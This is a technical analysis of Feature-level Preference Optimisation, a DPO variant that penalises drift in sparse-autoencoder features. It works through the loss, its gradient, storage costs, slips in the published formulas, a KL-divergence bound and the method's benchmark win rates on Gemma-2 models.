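A KL term on outputs depends only on how much the probabilities change. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.5 to an answer that explains why cold water works and 0.5 to an equally correct one that opens by praising the user's question. Raising either to 0.9 produces a KL divergence of 0.37. A trainer may want the explanation and not the flattery, but adjusting $\beta$ cannot penalise one change more than the other, because it scales both penalties equally.

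Sun and colleagues make a similar objection in terms of weights. They argue that KL penalties shrink the whole update or penalise drift in general, without removing the part of the update that damages older abilities. If an update is (1, 1), where the first entry damages an old ability and the second improves safety, halving it halves both the damage and the benefit. Removing the harmful direction gives (0, 1), which keeps the full benefit. Their method estimates harmful directions from gradients on a small set of general-purpose data and removes them from each safety update. Applying it to supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO raised the average gain across their benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing only the harmful directions can therefore help, at least when someone has data that represent the abilities worth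 keeping.

SAE features offer another way to constrain changes selectively. If one feature tracked flattery and another tracked advice about stains, a trainer could penalise changes in the first and leave the second free to change, without having to tell them apart in the output probabilities. This requires features that separate wanted from unwanted changes, and a way to tell which features are which. A term that penalised drift in every feature equally would be as indiscriminate as the KL term.

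## How does the feature-level constraint enter the training loss?

FPO penalises drift in whichever features are largest in an answer, whatever they represent, so it works more like a cheaper KL term than like a selective constraint. Yin and colleagues keep the outer form of the DPO loss and change what goes inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u)\big],\qquad u=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma_{\mathrm{ref\text{-}LN}}-\delta_{\mathrm{FPO}}$$

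The first two terms give the gap between the policy's average log-probabilities for the two answers, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref\text{-}LN}}$ is a margin from the reference model, and $\delta_{\mathrm{FPO}}$ is the feature penalty. Yin and colleagues present DPO, SimPO and TDPO as special cases of the same pattern, each with a different gap, margin or penalty.

### The log-probability gap and the margin

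The derivation starts from DPO and divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, as SimPO does with log-probabilities. To keep the formulas short, write $m_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the policy's average log-probability per token and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's. The length-normalised version of DPO's $u$ is then

$$\beta\big[m_\theta(y_w)-m_\theta(y_l)\big]-\underbrace{\beta\big[m_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-m_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]}_{\gamma_{\mathrm{ref\text{-}LN}}}$$

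LN stands for "length-normalised". As in DPO, the margin varies from pair to pair.

In the red-wine question, the cold-water answer is the preferred one. The policy might give it an average log-probability of −1.0 and the hot-wash answer −1.3, while the reference model gives them −1.1 and −1.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Yin and colleagues used, the gap is $0.1\times0.3=0.03$ and the margin is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. Subtracting the margin from the gap leaves 0.02 before the penalty.

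This number is small because of the length normalisation. If the cold-water answer has 20 tokens and the hot-wash answer has 10, the policy's total log-probabilities are −20 and −13 and the reference model's are −22 and −12, so ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$ would give $u=0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$, fifteen times as much. SimPO also uses averages, but it compensates with a much larger $\beta$. Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 in their SimPO runs but list 0.1 for FPO. This choice affects the gradient, as explained below.

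### How FPO measures feature drift

The penalty needs a single number for how far an answer's features have drifted. FPO calculates it in four steps.

The trainer runs the prompt and answer through the policy, takes the activation vector at one layer for every token, and passes each vector through the encoder of a pre-trained SAE. This gives a value $f_{\theta,i}^{\,t}$ for each feature $i$ at each token $t$. The reference model's activations go through the same encoder to give $f_{\mathrm{ref},i}^{\,t}$. The SAE's weights stay fixed, and the loss does not use its decoder. For Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues use an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 25, the model's last layer (numbering starts at 0).

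Next, pooling averages each feature over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\bar f_{\theta,i}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_{\theta,i}^{\,t}$$

The trainer then picks the features to compare. These are the $k$ largest pooled features of the policy together with the $k$ largest of the reference model:

$$I=\mathrm{top}_k(\bar f_\theta)\cup\mathrm{top}_k(\bar f_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Finally, the drift is the sum of the squared differences over these features, divided by $k$:

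$$D(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I}\big(\bar f_{\theta,i}-\bar f_{\mathrm{ref},i}\big)^2$$

Here is an invented example for the hot-wash answer with $k=2$ and only four features:

| Feature | Policy | Reference model | Squared difference | In the union? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Yes, top two in both models |
| Giving instructions | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Yes, top two in the policy |
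| Heat | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 | Yes, top two in the reference model |
| Politeness | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | No |

The drift is $D=(0+0.64+0.36)/2=0.5$. The union matters because training can strengthen some features and weaken others. Using only the reference model's top two would leave out the growth in "giving instructions", and using only the policy's would leave out the decline in "heat". "Politeness" has quadrupled but is still too small to enter either list, so FPO leaves the change out of $D$. Yin and colleagues select the largest features, arguing that they are probably the most influential. A small feature could still matter, for example if it marked the start of a refusal.

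Pooling also hides some changes. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the "heat" feature has the values 6 and 0 in the reference model and 0 and 6 in the policy. The average is 3 in both, so the drift is zero even though its activation has moved from one token to the other. Such differences can't cancel in TDPO's sum over positions, because a KL divergence is never negative.

### From drift to penalty

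FPO puts this drift into the TDPO-2 term, in place of the summed KL divergence:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FPO}}=\alpha\Big(\beta D(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient from TDPO-2. Suppose the drift is 0.5 on the hot-wash answer, as in the table, and 0.1 on the cold-water answer. With $\alpha=0.5$, the penalty is $0.5\times(0.05-0.01)=0.02$. Putting the three parts together gives

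$$u=0.03-0.01-0.02=0,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(0)\approx0.693$$

Without the penalty, $u$ would be 0.02 and the loss 0.683. The policy favours the cold-water answer more than the reference model does, but the penalty for the extra feature drift on the hot-wash answer exactly cancels this gain, so the loss is the same as at the start of training.

Since $\beta$ multiplies every term, it can come out as a common factor:

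$$u=\beta\Big\{\big[m_\theta(y_w)-m_\theta(y_l)\big]-\big[m_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-m_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]-\alpha\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]\Big\}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much feature drift counts relative to log-probability. With $\alpha=0.5$, one extra unit of drift on the rejected answer cancels a gain of 0.5 in the average log-probability gap. FPO sets no maximum for drift, and the policy can drift any distance if the log-probability gap grows enough to offset it, so the word "constraint" is a little strong.

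How strongly a given $\alpha$ penalises drift depends on the SAE, because drift is in squared units of feature value and activations are larger in some models and layers than in others. If every feature value doubled, $D$ and the penalty at the same $\alpha$ would be four times as large. Yin and colleagues use 0.5, the value Zeng and colleagues chose for TDPO, and also found it preferable in their own tests with Gemma-2-2B. But in TDPO the coefficient multiplies a KL divergence, which has different units, so anyone using another SAE should probably retune $\alpha$.

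Replacing the KL divergence also weakens the theoretical basis of the loss. In TDPO-1 the KL term follows from the method's starting assumptions. Zeng and colleagues give each possible next token $z$ a value $Q(z)$, the total reward to expect after choosing it, and they show that under the best policy

$$Q(z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}+\beta\log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for every token at that position. They then score each chosen token by its advantage, which is its $Q$ minus the reference model's average $Q$ over all possible next tokens. The subtraction removes $\log Z$ and adds $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, because the KL divergence is exactly minus the reference model's average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Adding up the advantages over each answer and putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the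 TDPO-1 loss, KL terms included.

FPO's penalty, a squared distance between features, is an analogy and does not follow from any such derivation. TDPO-2 had already departed from the derivation by adding $\alpha$ and the stop-gradient, and length normalisation is a further departure. Yin and colleagues support the penalty separately with a bound that relates feature distance to KL divergence.

### What the penalty does to the gradient

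Differentiating the loss shows which quantities training actually changes:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta m_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta m_\theta(y_l)-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta D(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The margin drops out of the gradient because the reference model never changes, and $D(y_w)$ drops out because of the stop-gradient. Gradient descent therefore raises the preferred answer's average log-probability, lowers the rejected answer's, and reduces feature drift on the rejected answer. No part of the gradient directly reduces drift on the preferred answer. The same weights process both answers, so reducing drift on the rejected answer may also reduce it on the preferred one, especially if the answers are similar.

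The preferred answer's drift still affects the value of the loss. If this drift were 0.9 instead of 0.1 in the example, $\delta_{\mathrm{FPO}}$ would be −0.02, $u$ would be 0.04, and the loss would fall to 0.673. The stop-gradient blocks the gradient through this term, so training does not increase the drift to lower the loss. However, a lower FPO loss does not always mean less drift, so anyone monitoring a run should track $D(y_w)$ and $D(y_l)$ separately.

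The factor $\sigma(-u)$ multiplies the penalty's gradient because the penalty is inside the log-sigmoid. Zeng and colleagues write the same weight for TDPO-1 as $\sigma(-u+\delta)$, since their $u$ leaves out the penalty. They point out that a larger penalty raises the weight, so pairs with large excess drift on the rejected answer get stronger updates. In the example, $u=0$ and the weight is 0.5, so $\nabla_\theta D(y_l)$ is multiplied by $0.5\times0.1\times0.5=0.025$ and the gradient of each average log-probability by 0.05.

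A trainer could instead add the penalty outside the log-sigmoid, as a separate term $\lambda D(y_l)$. The penalty would then keep the same coefficient throughout training, even on pairs the policy had already learned. FPO puts the penalty inside, so the same weight scales both the gradient that separates the answers and the gradient that limits drift. This weight is 0.95 at $u=-3$ but only 0.05 at $u=3$, where FPO would do little to reverse drift.

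With the published settings, though, $u$ probably never gets near 3. Because FPO combines per-token averages with $\beta=0.1$, even $u=0.5$ would require the policy to widen the average gap by 5 per token beyond the reference model's, multiplying the ratio between typical token probabilities by about 150. Widening the gap by 1 per token is already a large change, but it would only lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.475. Nearly every pair therefore gets almost the same weight, and training keeps widening the gap on pairs the policy has already learned. This loses most of the benefit of DPO's weighting, which helps to keep the model from degenerating. The learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and the single pass through the data may do as much as the loss itself to keep drift small in FPO.

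The gradient of the drift has a simple form for as long as the set of compared features stays the same:

$$\nabla_\theta D(y_l)=\frac{2}{k}\sum_{i\in I}\big(\bar f_{\theta,i}-\bar f_{\mathrm{ref},i}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\bar f_{\theta,i}$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every difference is zero and the penalty has no effect on the first update. Its effect then grows in proportion to the drift. In the table, it would push "giving instructions" down and "heat" up. But a feature that falls to zero at every token gets no gradient, because the slope of a ReLU or JumpReLU is zero for inactive features. If training switched "heat" off completely, its squared difference would still add to the loss, but the penalty could not directly switch it back on.

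The features depend only on the weights before the SAE, so the penalty gives no gradient to later layers. Yin and colleagues suggest this as a reason why placing the SAE in an early layer worked worse.

The penalty also does not directly prevent likelihood displacement. Suppose both of the policy's averages fell by 0.5, to −1.5 and −1.8, while the drift values stayed the same. The gap between the averages would still be 0.3 and the loss would still be 0.693, even though the policy would now assign the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference model does. The penalty could protect against this only indirectly, through the features.

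### Storing the reference model's results in advance

The reference model contributes a margin and a set of pooled features to the loss, and neither changes during training. Yin and colleagues therefore run the reference model over the whole dataset once, store the results, and remove the model from memory before training begins. Each training step then reads the stored values for its pairs. DPO's margins can be stored in the same way. FPO adds a drift penalty, and the reference features it needs are also small enough to store.

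For $N$ preference pairs, the margins take up $N$ numbers, and the features take up $k$ numbers for each of the two answers in a pair. The paper gives the storage for the features as $O(2Nk)$, compared with $O(2NV)$ for TDPO, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With 60,000 pairs, $k=50$ and Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the features take up 6 million numbers and TDPO's probabilities take up 31 billion. At two bytes per number, the features need 12 megabytes, plus about the same again to record which features they are, and the probabilities need 61 gigabytes.

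The comparison understates FPO's advantage. TDPO needs those probabilities at every position of every answer, so storing them would take $2NVT$ numbers for answers of $T$ tokens. At 300 tokens per answer, the 61 gigabytes become about 18 terabytes. In practice, TDPO keeps the reference model loaded and recalculates the probabilities at each step. FPO avoids this, but it still needs the policy's next-token probabilities to calculate the log-probability gap. The saving therefore applies only to the reference model and the KL calculation. Yin and colleagues found that FPO used about 17% less GPU memory than TDPO-2.

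Storing only $k$ features per answer causes a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The union can include a feature that is in the policy's top $k$ but not the reference model's, and that feature's reference value won't have been stored. In the table's example, the store would hold the reference values for "laundry" and "heat" but not the 0.8 for "giving instructions". If the software treated the missing value as zero, that feature's squared difference would be $1.6^2=2.56$ instead of 0.64, and the drift would be 1.46 instead of 0.5. The drift would also jump whenever a new feature entered the policy's top $k$.

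A large enough $k$ would avoid the problem, because all the missing values really would be zero. Few features are active at any one token, but different tokens activate different features, so an average over a few hundred tokens can have far more non-zero entries than a single token does. The paper's list of training settings doesn't give $k$. Storing every pooled feature is safest, and takes only about 4 gigabytes for 16,000 features and both answers in 60,000 pairs, at two bytes per number.

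The reference model's feature activations can be stored in advance only for a fixed set of answers. If the SAE or the layer changes, the reference model has to process the dataset again. A method that samples new answers during training would need the reference model throughout.

### Problems in the printed formulas

The formulas above correct or interpret several slips in the FPO paper, which Yin and colleagues published at ICML in July 2025. Some of these slips would change the results if implemented as written.

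One mistake, in the equation that introduces the length-normalised margin (Equation 9), doesn't affect the final loss. The left-hand side starts from the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which already subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, and then subtracts the margin as well. In the worked example, this would give $0.03-0.01-0.01=0.01$ before the penalty instead of 0.02. The right-hand side and the final loss both subtract the margin only once.

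The pooling formula matters more. The text describes average pooling, but the formula adds up the feature values without dividing by $T$. Squaring then multiplies the drift by $T^2$. For the 10-token hot-wash answer, 0.5 becomes 50, and for the 20-token cold-water answer, 0.1 becomes 40. The penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.5, which is much larger than the 0.02 it is meant to balance, and the loss rises to 0.96. Longer answers would also count as drifting more, even with the same change per token. The intended formula is almost certainly the average, since that matches both the text and the length-normalised log-probabilities.

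The paper calls $D$ a mean squared error but divides by $k$. The union holds between $k$ and $2k$ features, so $D$ is a true mean only when both models have the same top features. In the table, dividing by 3, the number of features compared, would give 0.33 instead of 0.5. Dividing by $k$ has some merit, because with a true mean, adding a feature that had hardly changed would lower the measured drift.

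The definition of the union is also ambiguous. It selects the largest features of $\mathbf{c}^{(t,\ell)}$, the paper's symbol for the features at a single token $t$, but the drift compares features pooled across tokens. A programmer could select the top $k$ after pooling, as above, or select the top $k$ at each token and combine the lists. If "heat" has the value 9 at one token of a 10-token answer and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.9. That may be too low for the pooled top $k$, but "heat" would easily be in the top $k$ at its own token. The storage estimate of $k$ numbers per answer fits only the first reading, because combining the lists could give up to $Tk$ features.

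The paper links to a code repository called Feature-Alignment. Anyone who wants to reproduce FPO should check how that code pools and selects features and how it handles missing reference values, since two implementations that follow the paper could apply penalties of very different strength with the same $\alpha$.

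## Does keeping sparse features close keep the model's outputs close?

If every SAE feature at every token stays close to its reference value, and the SAE reconstructs activations well, the model's next-token probabilities must stay close too. Yin and colleagues prove a version of this in an appendix. But the FPO loss measures much less than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the loss they trained with.

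### The theorem and its three conditions

The theorem concerns a single token position. Let $\Delta\mathbf f$ be the difference between the policy's and the reference model's full vectors of SAE features, $\Delta\mathbf h$ the difference between their last-layer activations, and $\Delta\mathbf z$ the difference between their logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Yin and colleagues argue that a small $\Delta\mathbf f$ implies a small $\Delta\mathbf h$, which implies a small $\Delta\mathbf z$, which implies a small KL divergence. They need three conditions:

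- **Accurate reconstruction.** The SAE rebuilds both models' activations to within a small distance $\epsilon$. The decoder's bias cancels when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other, so $\Delta\mathbf h\approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\Delta\mathbf f$.
- **Bounded operator norm.** The logits are a linear function of the activation, $\mathbf z=W_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf h$, so $\Delta\mathbf z\approx W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{dec}}\Delta\mathbf f$. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the norm of this product is at most $M$, then $\|\Delta\mathbf z\|\le M\|\Delta\mathbf f\|$.
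- **Small logit differences.** $\Delta\mathbf z$ is small enough for a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence to hold. Yin and colleagues expect this because $\Delta\mathbf z$ starts at zero and the learning rate is very low.

The result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\frac{M^2}{2}\,\|\Delta\mathbf f\|^2$$

With $M=10$ and a squared feature change of 0.01, the bound is 0.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This allows a sizeable change. If the reference model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.5 nats would mean the policy gave that token a probability of only 61%.

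Some finite $M$ exists for any two fixed matrices, so only the size of $M$ matters in the second condition. Yin and colleagues don't report $M$ for Gemma, so the bound has no numerical value for the models they trained.

### Why the changes need not be small

The third condition is unnecessary. Write $\mathrm{lse}(\mathbf z)=\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$ for the log-sum-exp function. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives, with no approximation,

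$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathrm{lse}(\mathbf z_{\mathrm{ref}}+\Delta\mathbf z)-\mathrm{lse}(\mathbf z_{\mathrm{ref}})-p_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top\Delta\mathbf z$$

The slope of log-sum-exp at $\mathbf z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the right-hand side is the gap between the function and its tangent plane. Such a gap is called a Bregman divergence, and *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) states the same relation for the whole class of distributions known as exponential families. Taylor's formula expresses the gap through the function's curvature along the way from $\mathbf z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\mathbf z_\theta$:

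$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\int_0^1(1-t)\;\Delta\mathbf z^\top H(\mathbf z_{\mathrm{ref}}+t\,\Delta\mathbf z)\,\Delta\mathbf z\;dt$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) has a short proof that its eigenvalues never exceed 1/2. The quantity $\Delta\mathbf z^\top H\Delta\mathbf z$ is the variance of the entries of $\Delta\mathbf z$ when tokens are drawn with the softmax probabilities. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range is at most $2\|\Delta\mathbf z\|^2$, so the variance is at most $\tfrac12\|\Delta\mathbf z\|^2$. The integral of $1-t$ contributes another factor of 1/2:

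$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\le\frac14\|\Delta\mathbf z\|^2\le\frac{M^2}{4}\|\Delta\mathbf f\|^2$$

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) and *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) both prove that the first inequality holds for logit changes of any size. In the example, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.25 nats. The factor of two comes from the largest eigenvalue, which Yin and colleagues take to be 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) lists nine papers that assume 1 for the same constant, and proves that 1/2 is correct and can't be lowered.

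The sharper bound can be close to the true KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives two words a probability of 1/2 each, and the policy raises one logit by 0.71 and lowers the other by 0.71. Then $\|\Delta\mathbf z\|=1$, the bound is 0.25, and the KL divergence is 0.23.

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* also gives a linear bound, $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\mathbf z\|$, which is tighter for large changes. With $\|\Delta\mathbf z\|=10$, the quadratic bound is 25 nats and the linear bound is about 14 nats.

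Both bounds can be far too loose for a large vocabulary. Raising all of Gemma 2's 256,128 logits by 0.01 leaves every probability unchanged, but $\tfrac14\|\Delta\mathbf z\|^2$ is 6.4. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) instead gives a bound of one eighth of the squared range of the logit changes, which is zero here. A usable bound for Gemma could start from that version and a measurement of how large the range can get for a given change in the features.

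The reconstruction condition can't be dropped in the same way. The two models' reconstruction errors can point in opposite directions, so the exact statement is

$$\|\Delta\mathbf z\|\le M\|\Delta\mathbf f\|+2\epsilon\,\|W_{\mathrm{out}}\|$$

The printed proof treats the approximation as an equality and so omits the last term. With $M=10$, a feature change of 0.1, $\|W_{\mathrm{out}}\|=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the two terms are 1 and 2. Restoring the last term raises the bound on the KL divergence from 0.25 to 2.25 nats. If no feature changed, the bound would still be 1 nat.

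### What the trained loss leaves out

The theorem requires comparing every feature at every token, but the loss averages each feature over the answer and compares only the top $k$. The last line of the proof makes this difference easy to miss because it sums over the "top $m$" features, which looks like the loss. However, $m$ is the total number of features in the SAE, so the sum includes all of them.

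Changes at different tokens can cancel in the average, as in the earlier "heat" example, even when they have a large effect on the output. Suppose a feature rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at the next, which leaves the drift $D$ at zero. Suppose also that the reference model gives two words a probability of 50% each at both positions, and that the feature adds its value to the first word's logit and subtracts it from the second's. The policy then gives the first word a probability of 88% at one position and 12% at the other. The KL divergence is 0.43 nats at each position, but neither change affects the penalty.

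In general, if $\Delta f_i^{\,t}$ is the change in feature $i$ at token $t$, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\Delta f_i^{\,t}\big)^2=\big(\Delta\bar f_i\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\Delta f_i^{\,t}\big)$$

The theorem requires the left-hand side to be small. FPO penalises only the first term on the right, so the changes can vary from token to token without penalty. Pooled drift is therefore a lower bound on the quantity in the theorem, but a guarantee would require an upper bound.

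Averaging also dilutes changes that don't cancel. If a feature changes by 3 at only one token of a 300-token answer, the squared change at that token is 9, but the feature's average changes by 0.01, which gives a squared difference of 0.0001.

$D$ also leaves out changes to features outside the top $k$. If 25 of these features each change by 0.2 at some token, their squared changes add up to 1, which is a hundred times the 0.01 in the earlier example.

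The constraint also misses changes in the reconstruction error, because no feature records them, so comparing more features wouldn't help. These changes can still affect the output, especially in the residual stream, where FPO applies its SAE. The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer adds to and passes on. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions damaged next-token prediction more in the residual stream than in the attention or MLP sub-layers, although the SAEs left a similar share of the variance unexplained at all three. They suggest that even small errors in the residual stream can have a large effect.

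None of these changes increases the penalty, so gradient descent can still widen the log-probability gap through them. In addition, the theorem bounds the KL divergence only at the token positions of the answers in the training data, but the policy may later write quite different answers. TDPO's KL term has the same limitation.

FPO doesn't need pooling to be efficient. With 50 active features per token, 60,000 answer pairs and 300 tokens per answer, storing every active reference feature at every token would take 1.8 billion numbers, or 3.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, plus about the same again for their indices. A penalty on those features would match the theorem much more closely. Storing the raw activations would take about 166 gigabytes, but penalising their drift directly would remove the reconstruction condition. The SAE saves storage and may let a trainer choose which concepts to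 constrain, but the guarantee on the KL divergence would be simpler without it.

### From activations to logits in Gemma 2

The theorem treats the logits as a linear function of the last-layer activation, but in Gemma 2 they aren't quite linear. The last block is followed by a normalisation, the output matrix and a cap on the logits (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*).

The logit cap does not weaken the bound. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the cap as $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Its slope is never more than 1, so it cannot increase the difference between two logits. If a raw logit rises from 20 to 22, the capped logit rises from 17.5 to 18.8.

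Normalisation is more awkward. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes Gemma 2's version as

$$\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf h)=\frac{1+\boldsymbol\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf h)}\,\mathbf h$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the activation's entries and $\boldsymbol\gamma$ is a set of learned gains. Doubling an activation leaves the logits unchanged, although it would roughly double the active features. Here FPO would penalise a change that has no effect on the output. The opposite case is the one that threatens the guarantee. When the RMS is small, dividing by it magnifies any change in direction, so the same $\Delta\mathbf h$ can change the logits ten times as much at an RMS of 0.5 as at an RMS of 5. The theorem can be repaired by assuming that the RMS never falls below some value $r$ in either model:

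$$\|\Delta\mathbf z\|\le\frac{\|W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(1+\boldsymbol\gamma)\|}{r}\,\|\Delta\mathbf h\|$$

The bound keeps its form, but the constant now depends on the activations as well as on the matrices.

The proof also implicitly assumes that both models use the same output matrix, but training can change the policy's copy. Gemma 2 ties its embeddings, so the same matrix embeds input tokens and produces the logits, and full fine-tuning updates it. The logits then differ by an extra term, the change in $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ multiplied by the normalised activation, which can be non-zero even if the last-layer activations are identical. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who compare two inputs to one model, state that a set of internal states fixes the output only if the weights are the same in both runs, whereas FPO compares two models whose weights differ. Freezing the output matrix and the final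 gains would remove the problem.

The guarantee does not hold at all if the SAE is at an earlier layer. In Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 is followed by 13 more blocks, whose attention layers mix information from different positions. More importantly, training can change the weights of those blocks. If it changed only those weights, the features at layer 12 would stay exactly the same however much the outputs changed. The theorem therefore applies to FPO's default for Gemma-2-2B, which is the last layer, but not to the runs with an SAE at an earlier one. The published settings for Gemma-2-9B don't include the layer, so the theorem applies there only if the SAE was at layer 41, the last of the model's 42 layers.

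### Do the two kinds of drift shrink together in practice?

Yin and colleagues offer measurements to show that their penalty works well without a guarantee. They trained Gemma-2-2B with several methods, including DPO, SimPO, TDPO and FPO. They then calculated TDPO's summed KL divergence $K$ on preferred and rejected answers, and used it to compute the KL margin, $|\beta K(y_l)-\beta K(y_w)|$. They also calculated a margin in feature drift on 32 response sets. They report that the two margins were highly consistent, with methods that reduced one also reducing the other.

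This is evidence against the worst case. Changes at different tokens can't cancel in $K$, and because $K$ depends on the output probabilities, it includes the effects of small features and reconstruction errors. If most of FPO's drift had been in changes the penalty doesn't measure, its feature margin would have been small and its KL margin large. But Yin and colleagues describe FPO's control of KL as excellent. With such cautious training settings, the policy apparently drifted little in ways the penalty doesn't measure.

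However, the margin can be small even when the policy has drifted far from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, $K$ values of 8 on the rejected answer and 3 on the preferred one give a margin of 0.5, while values of 60 and 58 give a margin of only 0.2 despite much more drift. The separate KL curves for preferred and rejected answers are therefore more informative about drift than the margin, but the paper has no matching pair of curves for feature drift.

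The definition of the feature margin, $|D(y_l)-\beta D(y_w)|$, also probably contains a misprint, since it applies $\beta$ only to the second term. With $\beta=0.1$ and drifts of 0.5 on the rejected answer and 0.1 on the chosen one, it gives 0.49, almost all of it from the rejected answer. The penalty's formula would give $0.1\times(0.5-0.1)=0.04$ before scaling by $\alpha$. If the plotted values follow the printed definition, they mostly show drift on rejected answers.

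Agreement across methods does not show that constraining features *causes* the KL divergence to stay low, either. A method that changes the model less will usually score lower on both measures, whatever its penalty. The methods also differ in length normalisation and the size of $\beta$. A better test would be to train FPO with several values of $\alpha$, including zero, while keeping everything else fixed, and record $K$ for each answer. Yin and colleagues varied $\alpha$, but they report only accuracy and entropy for those runs, not KL.

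Even a perfect match between methods wouldn't make the two measures interchangeable, because a small KL divergence doesn't imply a small internal change. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a two-outcome example where the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the squared difference in log-probabilities grows without limit. If the probability of a rare word falls from 1% to 0.01%, the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, but the squared log-difference for that word is 21. A feature penalty might be large for such a change even though a KL penalty would be small. Comparing average margins across a few methods can't show whether this is true of FPO's penalty.

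## Does the feature-level constraint produce better models?

FPO produces models about as good as those from other preference optimisation methods. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, it most clearly outperformed a model with no preference training, while most of its leads over DPO, TDPO and SimPO were small enough to be due to chance. The feature penalty itself seems to make outputs slightly more varied but slightly less accurate. FPO's best-supported advantage over TDPO-2 is that it uses less memory.

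### The experiment

Yin and colleagues first fine-tuned the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraChat-200K, a set of example conversations, so that every method began from the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model at each size. They then trained with each method for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, using a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. The FPO runs used SAEs with about 16,000 features.

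The comparison used three sets of questions. On AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 complex technical problems), GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench (80 questions), it scored each answer from 1 to 10. Each pair contained one answer from FPO and one from an alternative method, so a 50% win rate means a tie. This tests directly which method is better, but the win rates aren't comparable with published scores, because AlpacaEval 2 usually pairs a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own.

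The tuning slightly favoured FPO. Yin and colleagues tried 15 combinations of layer, $\alpha$ and stop-gradient for FPO on Gemma-2-2B and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and variety. For the other methods, they used the settings given in the original papers and searched only for missing ones. They ran SimPO with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the lowest values in the ranges that Meng and colleagues found to work well.

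### Win rates

The table gives FPO's win rate against each alternative and, for MT-Bench, its lead in points. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often FPO would win if both answers were equally long.

| Model | FPO against | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 54.7% | 55.1% | 53.2% | +0.5 |
| 2B | DPO | 51.7% | 50.8% | 51.6% | +0.1 |
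| 2B | TDPO-1 | 51.5% | 54.4% | 51.4% | +0.3 |
| 2B | TDPO-2 | 50.9% | 54.0% | 50.6% | +0.2 |
| 2B | SimPO | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.4% | +0.4 |
| 9B | SFT | 51.2% | 52.4% | 53.4% | +0.3 |
| 9B | DPO | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% | +0.1 |
| 9B | TDPO-1 | 50.8% | 50.2% | 51.8% | +0.1 |
| 9B | TDPO-2 | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 0.0 |
| 9B | SimPO | 50.2% | 51.8% | 51.0% | +0.2 |

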